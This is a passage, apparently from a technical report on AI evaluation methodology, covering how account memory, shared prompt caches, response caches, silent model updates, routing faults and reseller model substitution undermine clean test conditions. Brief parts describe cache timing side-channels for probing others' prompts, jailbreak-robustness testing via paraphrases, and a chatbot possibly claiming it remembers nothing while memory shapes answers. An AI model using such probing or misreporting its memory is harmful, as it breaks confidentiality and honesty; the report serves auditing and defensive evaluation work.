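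The researchers trained small models, called decoders, to recover the secret from such patterns. In the best setups, the decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test set for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets for Opus. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

Those results depend on an instruction to protect a particular value, and ordinary account memory doesn't usually include one. The decoder's accuracy on Opus was no better than chance with a terse instruction but reached 64% per digit with a long and emphatic one.

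Another experiment by Fairoze and colleagues more closely resembles a memory product. They put random subsets of 15 memories from one user's profile into the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it routine writing tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from the output whether a given memory had been present. It detected 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly flagged 31.9% of those that were absent, a difference of 0.319. For a language model that looked only for explicit mentions, the difference was 0.058.

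The difference between these two rates has a direct connection to the clean-slate condition. Let P₁ be the distribution of outputs with the memory and P₀ the distribution without it. For any classifier,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to any set of outputs. A score of 0.319 therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.319, apart from sampling error. The clean-slate condition requires a distance of zero.

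The experiment covered only one profile and one model, and its 32% false-alarm rate is far too high to justify rejecting an account over a single answer. It also didn't involve deletion, so it isn't evidence that deleted memories persist. But it does mean that a memory that persists can change test answers while the chatbot says, truthfully or not, that it remembers nothing. A better check is to compare ordinary answers from cleared accounts with answers from accounts that never held the information.

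### Temporary chats, switches and deletion

The providers' one-off chats exclude most old memories, but each has exceptions. According to OpenAI, even an unpersonalized temporary chat in ChatGPT may draw on safety-relevant information from earlier conversations. If the evaluator saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat and can add to the account's memory, even if it started without personalization. The menu's availability may also differ from what was announced. Notebookcheck found the menu on a free German account in August, although the release notes listed only paid plans.

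Claude's incognito chats neither use existing memory nor add to it, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* states that Claude can still access custom styles and personal preferences in them. In the new version of the product, Claude also can't create files or run code in an incognito chat, so an evaluator who relies on this mode is testing a product with fewer tools. TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* describes a similar Gemini mode as making every conversation a one-off, and reports that Google launched it alongside a memory of past chats that is on by default.

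Switching memory off is different from erasing it. OpenAI says that if a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later turns it on again, the product may build new memories from the remaining chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* distinguishes pausing, which keeps the existing memory for later, from resetting, which permanently deletes it. A Claude user can also switch memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. Claude then neither uses memory nor searches old chats, but the chat stays in the history, where later conversations can find it. An evaluator should therefore also switch off the search of past chats, which is a separate setting.

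Gemini has separate switches for past chats and for information that the user asked it to save. A label reading "Your saved info" usually appears under an answer that used saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini may sometimes display the label incorrectly. OpenAI similarly warns that the sources shown under a ChatGPT answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Evaluators therefore cannot use either display to establish that an answer was free of memory.

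To delete a fact fully from ChatGPT, the user has to remove the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any files or connected apps that contain it. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and deletes nothing at the source. OpenAI does not say when deleted information will stop affecting answers. Anthropic, by contrast, says that a change to a memory entry applies to all later conversations, and that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. An evaluator could test both claims by planting facts.

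Anthropic's rules have also changed quickly. Under the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation removed it from the memory summary within 24 hours. Under the new version, memory entries stay until the user deletes them separately. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that switching memory off for an organization would permanently delete everyone's entries. By November, the same switch left the entries in place, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on. While memory was off, members could neither view nor delete their entries. A testing team that relied on the August warning in November would have wrongly believed that switching memory off had deleted its entries.

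A new account with memory and chat search off from the first message is a safer clean baseline than a cleared account. Some evaluators can't switch accounts, for example because the provider granted special access to a particular login. They should save a copy of the memory settings and the provider's current instructions before each round of tests, and wait at least the full stated deletion period after clearing anything.

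## Prompt caches shared between customers

Even if an evaluator opens a new account and switches memory off, the server may still hold a prompt cache of earlier requests. No memory screen lists what is in it. In 2024 several companies shared such caches among all their customers, so one customer's request could change how quickly another got an answer.

### How prefix reuse works

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then updates token i by mixing in information from the tokens up to that point:

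outputᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ, summed over j ≤ i, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d).

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of a key, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The sum stops at i, so the output for a token never depends on later tokens. This holds in every layer, because each layer takes only the outputs of the layer below as input.

Suppose two prompts share their first 4,750 tokens and differ in the last 250. The keys and values for the shared tokens are the same in both, so the server can keep them in a key-value (KV) cache after the first request. When the second request arrives, the server finds the longest stored opening that matches, loads its keys and values, and processes only the remaining 250 tokens. The match has to begin at the first token, so if the second prompt opened with a different word, the server would have to process all of it.

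The model then generates a new answer from the same probabilities it would have computed without the cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that the response is identical to the one the customer would get without caching. OpenAI says that caching does not change how the model generates tokens, but that identical requests may still produce different outputs.

A cache hit can slightly change the numbers a model returns. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Most replies took around 90 milliseconds and contained the same list. Replies that took about 35 milliseconds, apparently because of cache hits, differed from that list by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 per number. The researchers suspect that the cache stored its contents at lower precision.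 Some slow replies differed by at least as much, perhaps because they ran on other GPU models. The effect therefore seems similar in kind to the rounding noise from batching, and the tolerance that an evaluator estimates from repeated runs should cover both.

### The 2024 audit

In their study, Gu and colleagues at Stanford mainly wanted to find out which users shared a cache. They distinguish three levels of sharing. With per-user caching, a request can match only prompts from the same user. With per-organization caching, it can match prompts from anyone in the same company or team account. With global caching, it can match a prompt from any customer.

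The researchers tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, or 5,000 tokens. Nobody else was likely to have sent the same letters, so any cache hit had to come from the researchers' own requests. They limited each answer to one token, so the response time mostly reflected how long the model took to process the prompt.

To measure cache misses, the researchers timed fresh random prompts. To try to produce cache hits, they had one account send a prompt 1, 5 or 25 times, then timed a prompt from a second account with the same first 95% and a new ending. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order. They started with a single user in both roles, moved on to two users in one organization and then to users in two organizations, and stopped testing a provider once it showed no caching. The largest tests used about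 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each on the chat models, so an outside evaluator can easily afford them.

The audit found caching at 8 providers, 7 of which shared caches among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, this global sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization. This matches both companies' documentation, which helps confirm that the audit's method works.

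Gu and colleagues notified the companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending global sharing or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The list of seven is therefore out of date and isn't a sound basis for choosing a provider today.

### How large a difference the test can detect

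For each arm, let F(t) be the share of responses that arrived within t seconds. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for the largest gap, D, between the two curves. Gu and colleagues used the one-sided version, which counts a gap only where the hit arm is faster. With n timings per arm and no caching, the probability of a gap of at least D is approximately

p ≈ exp(−nD²).

The researchers required p to be below 10⁻⁸. For n = 250, this gives a gap between the curves of D = √(18.42/250), or about 0.271. The curves move in steps of 1/250, so the smallest gap that passes is 68/250, or 0.272. If 50 of the 250 uncached responses arrived within 300 milliseconds, at least 118 of the 250 in the hit arm would have to arrive within that time, unless the curves were far enough apart at some other time. Corrections for running several tests per provider raise the required gap to about 0.28.

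This threshold almost eliminates false alarms. Even a thousand tests of services without caching would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one. But the test can miss weak sharing. If only a share s of the requests in the hit arm actually reach the cache, then

F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) = s × [F_cached(t) − F_miss(t)] ≤ s,

apart from chance. With s below about 0.27, the test will usually fail however much time the cache saves.

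Random routing can produce such a low s. If there are 20 servers with separate caches and the first account sends a prompt once, the second account has a 5% chance of reaching the server that holds it. The chance rises to 23% after the first account sends five requests and 72% after 25. Only the 25-request case would pass the test. The results for OpenAI's embedding model had this pattern, with p-values of 0.41 after one request, 0.20 after five and about 10⁻¹⁹ after 25. Gu and colleagues suggest that multiple servers explain it.

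DeepSeek is a clearer case of timing failing to detect a cache. Its API reported cache hits, but response times showed no significant difference. The reported hits also confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size, but they varied it at only one provider. Where an API reports the number of cached tokens, evaluators should check that number as well as response times.

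### Current cache policies

The large providers now publish who can share a cache and for how long. The table draws on current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's rules for Azure OpenAI, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Service | Widest sharing | Lifetime | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, GPT-5.6 and later | One organization | At least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours on request; 24 hours at most | Choose explicit mode and mark no text for caching |
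| Claude API | One workspace within an organization | At least 5 minutes by default, or 1 hour on request; each use renews it | Off unless the developer requests it |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes and at most 1 hour; up to 24 hours with extended retention | Not given |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | One project | 24 hours at most | An administrator can switch it off for the project |

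These rules have exceptions. Anthropic's Managed Agents service always uses the cache, and Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform separates caches only by organization. The table does not cover Google's separate developer API for Gemini. Google's *Context caching* says that this API caches automatically by default for Gemini 2.5 and newer models, but does not say which customers or projects can share an entry.

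Cache lifetimes have grown. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, it said it always removed entries within an hour of their last use. For older models that support both the shorter setting and the 24-hour one, organizations without zero data retention now get the 24-hour setting by default. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers clear the cache manually, so an evaluator who wants an empty cache has to wait, opt out, or change the beginning of the prompt.

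Some outside evidence suggests that providers now keep customers' caches separate. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated part of the Stanford audit in November and December 2025 on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. It used 4,096-token prompts, 250 pairs of timings and the same 10⁻⁸ threshold, and also checked the reported cached-token counts. None of the three providers shared a cache between accounts when called directly. Fireworks had shared its cache globally in 2024, so this looks like a real change, though *CacheProbe* covered far fewer services than the Stanford audit.

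### Gateways that pool their customers

Many developers reach models through a gateway, a company or program that forwards requests to several providers. Evaluators who want to compare many models with one account may use one too. The gateway often uses its own credentials, so the provider treats all of the gateway's customers as one organization. Unrelated customers can then share a cache even if the provider follows its policy of separating caches by organization.

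Fahey found prompt caches shared between customers at OpenRouter, a large gateway. With Groq's model, every test across two OpenRouter accounts produced cache hits. With Fireworks, the timings differed (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵). With OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests across accounts reported a hit, far below Fahey's 50% cutoff. But the prompts were random, so even a dozen hits are hard to explain without sharing. The timing test did not detect these hits (p = 0.61). At that hit rate, the timing curves can differ by only about 0.048, and the test would need roughly 8,000 timings per arm to pass its threshold. The sharing disappeared when each account supplied its own provider key.

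Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, developed a test that needs only four requests, provided that the service reports cached tokens. Call the two customers Alice and Bob:

1. Alice sends a long random prompt. The cached count should be zero.
2. Bob sends the same prompt. A positive count means that Bob's request reused stored work from Alice's.
3. Alice sends it again. A positive count confirms that the service cached the prompt at all.
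4. Bob sends an unrelated random prompt. A zero rules out a service that reports hits on everything.

Without the third request, an evaluator could conclude that isolation is good when no cache had formed. Sun and colleagues count such a case as inconclusive.

The test covered 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's usage rankings between July 26 and August 1, 2026. Twelve had at least one route on which a cache hit crossed accounts, and these accounted for 33.7% of the eligible models' token volume. One was clearly negative, 11 were inconclusive and four went untested, so the true number is at least 12 and could be much higher. In a separate comparison on one route, hits crossed accounts in five of five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of five with customers' own keys. If the provider shared one cache among all its customers, hits should have crossed accounts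 in both cases.

A gateway can't easily separate its customers' caches by adding more credentials. Anthropic caps an organization at 100 workspaces, so a gateway with 101 customers and one organization has to put at least two customers in the same workspace. It could instead attach a separate cache label to each customer's requests. OpenAI supports such labels for GPT-5.6 and later, and says that separate labels help prevent one customer from probing another's cache. But Sun and colleagues found that a later program in the chain can drop or overwrite the label, so the evaluator has to test the whole path from account to provider.

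### What a shared cache reveals about a test

A shared cache can compromise an evaluator's confidentiality. Suppose an evaluator runs an unpublished biology test in which every question follows the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. Someone with a leaked copy of the instructions could send them through the same gateway and check for a cache hit. A hit would mean that some customer had sent them recently. It would not identify the customer, but it could reveal that the test was under way on that model.

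It is much harder for another customer to recover text they don't already have. Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice, partly because each guess goes into the cache and spoils the next measurement. On one production route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words of a target they had planted, each from a list of four possibilities, which amounts to finding one sequence out of 65,536 (4⁸). Real test questions allow far more than four choices per word, and many routes do not give such precise counts. Still, the result is a concern for evaluators whose questions follow a fixed template with a few blanks.

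Short prompts are mostly safe from this kind of probing, because providers cache only long ones. The minimum is 1,024 tokens for recent OpenAI models and 512 for the newest Claude models. For longer prompts, an evaluator can put a random string at the beginning so that nobody else's prompt will match. The evaluator then loses the discount for cached text, and should report the string because it is part of the tested prompt. The string does not hide the questions from the provider, which would take measures such as special hardware.

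When an evaluator's request matches a prompt cache entry from another customer, the server loads keys and values only for text that the evaluator also sent. It doesn't load anything the other customer wrote after the matching part, so a shared cache is not evidence that another customer's text contaminated the answers. The seven cases of global sharing in 2024 are therefore no reason to distrust benchmark scores from that time.

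With a shared prompt cache, the history h changes the response time but not the probabilities of the answer y, apart from rounding. But the clean-slate condition fails if the evaluator counts speed or cost as part of y. For example, an agent with a ten-minute limit might complete more steps when its instructions are already in the cache.

### Caches that return a stored answer

A different kind of cache saves the finished answer and returns it when the same request comes in again. *Response Caching* (Thomas, 2026) announced such a feature for OpenRouter in April. Developers switch it on with a setting in the request, and OpenRouter identifies repeats by the request's content, the model, the customer's API key and whether the answer is streamed. Including the API key should stop one customer from getting another's answer. Cloudflare's gateway cache can return the same answer for up to a month.

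If the gateway returns the first answer 99 more times in the 100-chat experiment, the correlation ρ between chats is 1 and the evaluator has only one independent answer. A system with a true 7% failure rate would appear to fail either 0% or 100% of the time. If the stored answer expired every hour and the evaluator sent 20 requests an hour for five hours, there would be five independent answers, and the standard error would be 11.4 points, compared with 2.6 for 100 independent answers.

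Some caches also answer a question with the stored answer to a similar one, which can bias the failure rate itself. An evaluator who sends 100 paraphrases to see which wording gets past a model's refusals may receive the refusal to the first wording every time and wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Gu and colleagues did not study such caches but expect that timing tests would work on them too. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that matching similar queries can create measurable time differences.

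Repeated text is the simplest sign of a stored answer. The evaluator requests something long and open-ended, such as a 200-word story, several times at a normal temperature. If two independent stories had a 95% chance of agreeing at each word, they would match completely with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so exact copies would be strong evidence of a stored answer. At temperature zero they would be weak evidence, because the model often generates the same text even without a cache.

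For comparison, the evaluator can send a second batch with a different random string in each prompt. If the copied responses disappear, the cache was matching exact requests. To look for a cache that matches similar requests, the evaluator can send pairs of questions that look almost alike but have different answers, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Austria?" Getting the stored answer to one question in response to the other would reveal such a cache.

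Timing and billing data can also help identify stored answers. A prompt cache speeds up only the start of an answer, whereas a stored answer can arrive in full almost at once. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* says that all billable usage counters read zero when an answer comes from the response cache. An evaluator should log these counters for every request and discard or separately count any answer that cost nothing.

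Provider documentation does not always make clear which kind of cache is in use. Google Cloud says that its automatic caching keeps inputs, outputs and data derived from them in memory. This does not necessarily mean that the cache replays whole answers, since it could store an output for reuse as part of the prompt in the next turn of a conversation. An evaluator who needs independent samples can switch caching off for the project before the first request and run the repeated-story test to confirm that it is off.

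## Whether a fixed model name keeps pointing to the same system

An evaluator who opens a new account, switches memory off and avoids every cache can still get different results from one day to the next, because the provider may have changed the system in between. Two clean sessions are comparable only if both ran on the same serving configuration: the weights, system prompt, filters, settings, software, hardware and routing that produce an answer. The clean-slate condition holds the declared configuration c fixed, but providers often declare only a model name.

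An undeclared change can also look like an effect of memory. Suppose the evaluator asks question q without memories on Monday, under configuration c₁, and with memories m on Tuesday, under c₂. The difference between the two failure rates is then

[P(failure | m, q, c₂) − P(failure | no memories, q, c₂)] + [P(failure | no memories, q, c₂) − P(failure | no memories, q, c₁)].

The left bracket is the effect of the memories and the right bracket is the effect of the update. Alternating between the two conditions from one request to the next mostly removes the update's effect, because both conditions then get about the same mix of configurations. Alternating doesn't help an evaluator compare today's result with last month's, or with another team's.

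### Names, versions and hashes

Under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition of stability, a model name can be stable for one user over an afternoon but unstable over a year or across regions. They call a claim about a model "bound" if the name stays stable wherever people will rely on the claim, and "unbound" if it doesn't. The claim "this model refuses 93% of these requests" asserts both that some system refused 93% of them and that the name still leads to that system. An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

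A general model name such as gpt-4o works like a branch name in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, in that it moves to newer versions by design. Git also identifies each saved version by a hash, a string computed from the contents, so any change to the contents produces a different hash. A dated snapshot name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is also meant to identify one version, but it isn't computed from the contents of the system. The system could therefore change while the name stayed the same, and evaluators have to trust the provider that it hasn't.

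In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

Under their definition, a name becomes unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations. An outside evaluator who sees only the model's answers can't easily tell whether a change of server was material.

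### What OpenAI's backend labels show

OpenAI has attached a label called system_fingerprint to some API answers. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, it represents the backend configuration that the model runs with. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label could serve as a stable reference. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests. They kept the temperature at zero and used the same seed (a number that fixes the random draws), account and network address throughout. They collected 69,600 labels, or 11,600 per name.

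| Model name | Share of the most common label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the names are dated snapshots, which researchers widely treat as fixed versions. The probability that two randomly drawn requests to the same name have the same label is Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of that name's requests with label i. This probability can't exceed the largest share, so it was at most 18.8% for the steadiest snapshot.

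OpenAI wrote in an early version of its guide that the label changes when a user changes the request settings or when OpenAI updates its serving setup, perhaps a few times a year. Ristea and Mavroudis kept the settings fixed, so either OpenAI now updates its setup far more often than that, or it runs many configurations side by side.

These numbers do not show that the models behaved differently. A new label may reflect new weights, or just a different type of GPU or a software version that only changes the rounding. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* states only that outputs may differ when the label does. Ristea and Mavroudis do not report whether answers with different labels differed more than answers with the same label. Their design suits this useful comparison because they sent the same prompt every time.

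Requests with the same label can still get different answers. OpenAI mentions a small chance of this even when the seed and settings also match, and Microsoft's *Reproducible output* describes some variability in that case as not uncommon.

The labels contain some information about the model version. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 labels with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says the general name pointed to the August version. No label appeared under two snapshots, so an evaluator could have used the labels to work out which snapshot a general name pointed to. The match was less complete for gpt-4.1, where 67 of 223 labels never appeared under the dated snapshot. Those labels may have been rare, or some requests may have gone elsewhere.

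OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer Responses interface doesn't include it. Evaluators should still log the label where they can get it, but they can't expect it for new models.

### Routing faults and staged changes

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail how a provider can serve the wrong configuration by accident. It covers three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. Anthropic served Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three kinds of hardware.

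One fault sent short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change increased the number of misrouted requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. That figure is compatible with the much lower share of misrouted requests because coding agents send many requests. At a constant rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 independently routed requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request.

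The requests were not independent, however. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that if the wrong server handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-up messages. Some users therefore got many degraded answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic does not say in the postmortem whether a user's new chats also went to the same server.

A test of 100 new chats could give a badly misleading result if all the chats went to the same server. Suppose the right server fails 7% of the time, the wrong one fails 20%, and 16% of traffic goes to the wrong one. If each chat were routed separately, the evaluator would expect a failure rate of about 9.1%. If all 100 went to one server, the evaluator would have an 84% chance of measuring about 7% and a 16% chance of measuring about 20%. The spread of the 100 answers wouldn't reveal the problem in either case. The route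 would be a form of hidden state, even though nobody had stored any text from the earlier chats.

The results also depended on where the evaluator bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, but it affected up to 16% of requests elsewhere. An evaluator using Vertex would have had almost no chance of encountering the fault.

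The other two faults affected token selection. From August 25, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer, so an English reply might contain Thai characters. A separate code change exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration. The bug depended on details such as batch size, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. An evaluator who checked the configuration with a single test prompt could easily have missed it.

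Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial trials of changes on a small group of users missed the faults for weeks. The evaluations were too noisy to detect what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), did not describe the misrouting period until September 9, five weeks after it began, and listed the issue as resolved. But according to the postmortem, the fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI only by September 16, and Bedrock by September 18. An evaluator who restarted a test on September 10 because of the incident record might still have received a few misrouted answers.

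A provider can also change the product while leaving the model alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
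- From April 16 to 20, the system prompt told Claude to keep its text short. In one evaluation, this cost both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 about 3%.

The API was unaffected, so an evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through it would have missed all three changes. Someone who tested Claude Code from April 11 to 15 would have missed them too. An automated test that never paused for an hour would not have triggered the idle-session bug. Anthropic told users in the product about the new default effort, but a tester who ran Claude Code from a script might not have read the notice.

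Anthropic notes that each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad and inconsistent degradation. Gradual rollouts make this confusion more likely. Suppose a provider gives an update to 5% of accounts, then 50%, then everyone. Until the rollout finishes, two evaluators can use the same model name on the same day and test different systems. Gradual rollouts also protect users by letting the provider catch a bad update before everyone gets it. An evaluator needs to know which group the test account was in, and does not need the provider to promise that there will be no rollouts.

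### Comparing two samples of answers

An evaluator without a reliable label can try to identify the system from its answers, which is called model fingerprinting (unrelated to OpenAI's system_fingerprint). Much of the research concerns model substitution, in which a company sells access to one model but serves another, usually a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing, published in 2025, treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The evaluator collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. The test then checks whether answers from different samples resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample. Let k(a, b) measure the similarity of two texts, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character or token. With a and a′ drawn from the service and b and b′ from the trusted copy, the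 discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

The discrepancy equals zero if the two sources have the same distribution. For one-word answers, with k equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, it reduces to Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two sources' probabilities for word i. If the trusted copy answers "42" 70% of the time and the service does so 40% of the time, and both otherwise answer "37", the discrepancy is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. To judge whether chance could explain a discrepancy, an evaluator can pool the answers, split them at random many times and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

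*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the reference weights. An endpoint is an address through which a service offers a model. The 11 endpoints did not necessarily run a different model, because some hosts store weights at lower precision to save money, which can also change the distribution of answers.

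### The audit of shadow APIs

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited resellers that offer well-known models in regions where the official provider doesn't sell access. They call such a service a shadow API if the reseller uses its own credentials and doesn't document how requests reach the model. They found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed venues.

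The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in total. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the closest model in a database. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three others (12.50%), the closest match was the advertised model, but the distance between them was unusually large.

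To measure the tool's errors, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three serving the model they claimed to serve and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing had a similar false alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed the substitutes 18.67% of the time. At a 3% rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance errors can't explain 11 mismatches.

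Still, not all 11 endpoints are evidence of a reseller cutting costs. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini most resembled the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini most resembled GPT-5. A dishonest seller would have little reason to substitute a more expensive model. It seems more likely that something else about those endpoints, such as an added system prompt, caused the classifier's errors, and the six test endpoints may not have reproduced such conditions. LLMmap can also identify only models in its database. When GPT-5 at two resellers most resembled the small open model GLM-4-9B, the true model may have been missing from the database. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about the model behind an endpoint but doesn't prove it.

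A match with the advertised model is also weak evidence that the endpoint behaves normally. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model scored about 37% through the resellers and 83.82% through Google's API. Each reseller's answers matched the official API's on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. Such similar rates may point to a common supplier or setting, but the audit could not establish the cause. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes how a gateway may silently drop part of the prompt or the response because of its own hidden limits, which could degrade results even when the model is the right one.

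A safety evaluation run through a reseller can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. On one jailbreak attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. On another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one reseller.

### A test based on one-word answers

Bruckner's test is one of the easiest to run. It relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o moved between 42, 37 and 57. The full set has ten tasks, such as naming a random color, animal or city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. An evaluator can run a shorter version as follows:

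1. Pick 16 of the 40 combinations of task and language.
2. Send each prompt 15 times to a trusted deployment of the claimed model, at temperature 1, with reasoning off and an instruction to answer in one word.
3. Send the same 240 requests to the service under test.
4. Standardize capitals, punctuation and numerals, then calculate the share of each answer to each prompt.
5. For each prompt, compare the trusted shares P with the tested shares Q using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. It is 0 for identical shares and 1 when the two have no answer in common.
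6. Average the 16 divergences and accept the model's claimed identity if the average is below a threshold chosen in advance.

Bruckner estimated the error rates from 165 models on OpenRouter, comparing two halves of one model's answers in each honest trial and halves from two different models in each dishonest trial. The median distance was 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different ones. At the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutes are equally common, each error rate was 10.6% with eight prompts, 9.5% with 16 and 7.3% with all 40. The shorter version costs between hundredths of a cent and a few cents per audit.

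At these error rates, a single flag justifies further investigation but doesn't prove substitution. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints have a substitute. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 7.3%, the test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950, so only 40% of its flags would be correct.

The errors would probably be higher in practice, because the two halves of a model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of hosts, while an evaluator usually has to compare two separate deployments. Bruckner had 34 pairs in which different companies hosted the same model. In the split-half trials, a randomly chosen pair of different models was farther apart than a pair of the same model 97.1% of the time. This fell to 88.0% when the reference came from another host. Ten of the 34 pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Some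 of those hosts may have been serving a degraded model, and others may have used different software. Even GPT-4 through Azure and through OpenAI was 0.392 apart.

Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, and some leading chat models that, for no visible reason, used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer. The test therefore doesn't cover many of the systems that a safety evaluator would most want to check. Bruckner left refusals out of the comparison so that a change in safety filters would not look like a change of model. That is sensible for catching a dishonest reseller, but a provider could tighten its filters, double the refusal rate and still pass, even though the evaluator's earlier safety results no longer applied.

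### Substitution of a few requests

A company can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, which is hard to detect from averages. Suppose the advertised model always answers 42 and the substitute always answers 47. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the mixed answers and the advertised model's answers is about 0.05, well below the 0.140 that Bruckner found between two halves of the same model's answers.

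Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. They run that model themselves and calculate the surprisal of each token in an answer, sₜ = −ln qₜ, where qₜ is the probability the model gives to the token that the service returned. They then compare it with the average surprisal Hₜ that the model's own choices would have at that point:

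z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

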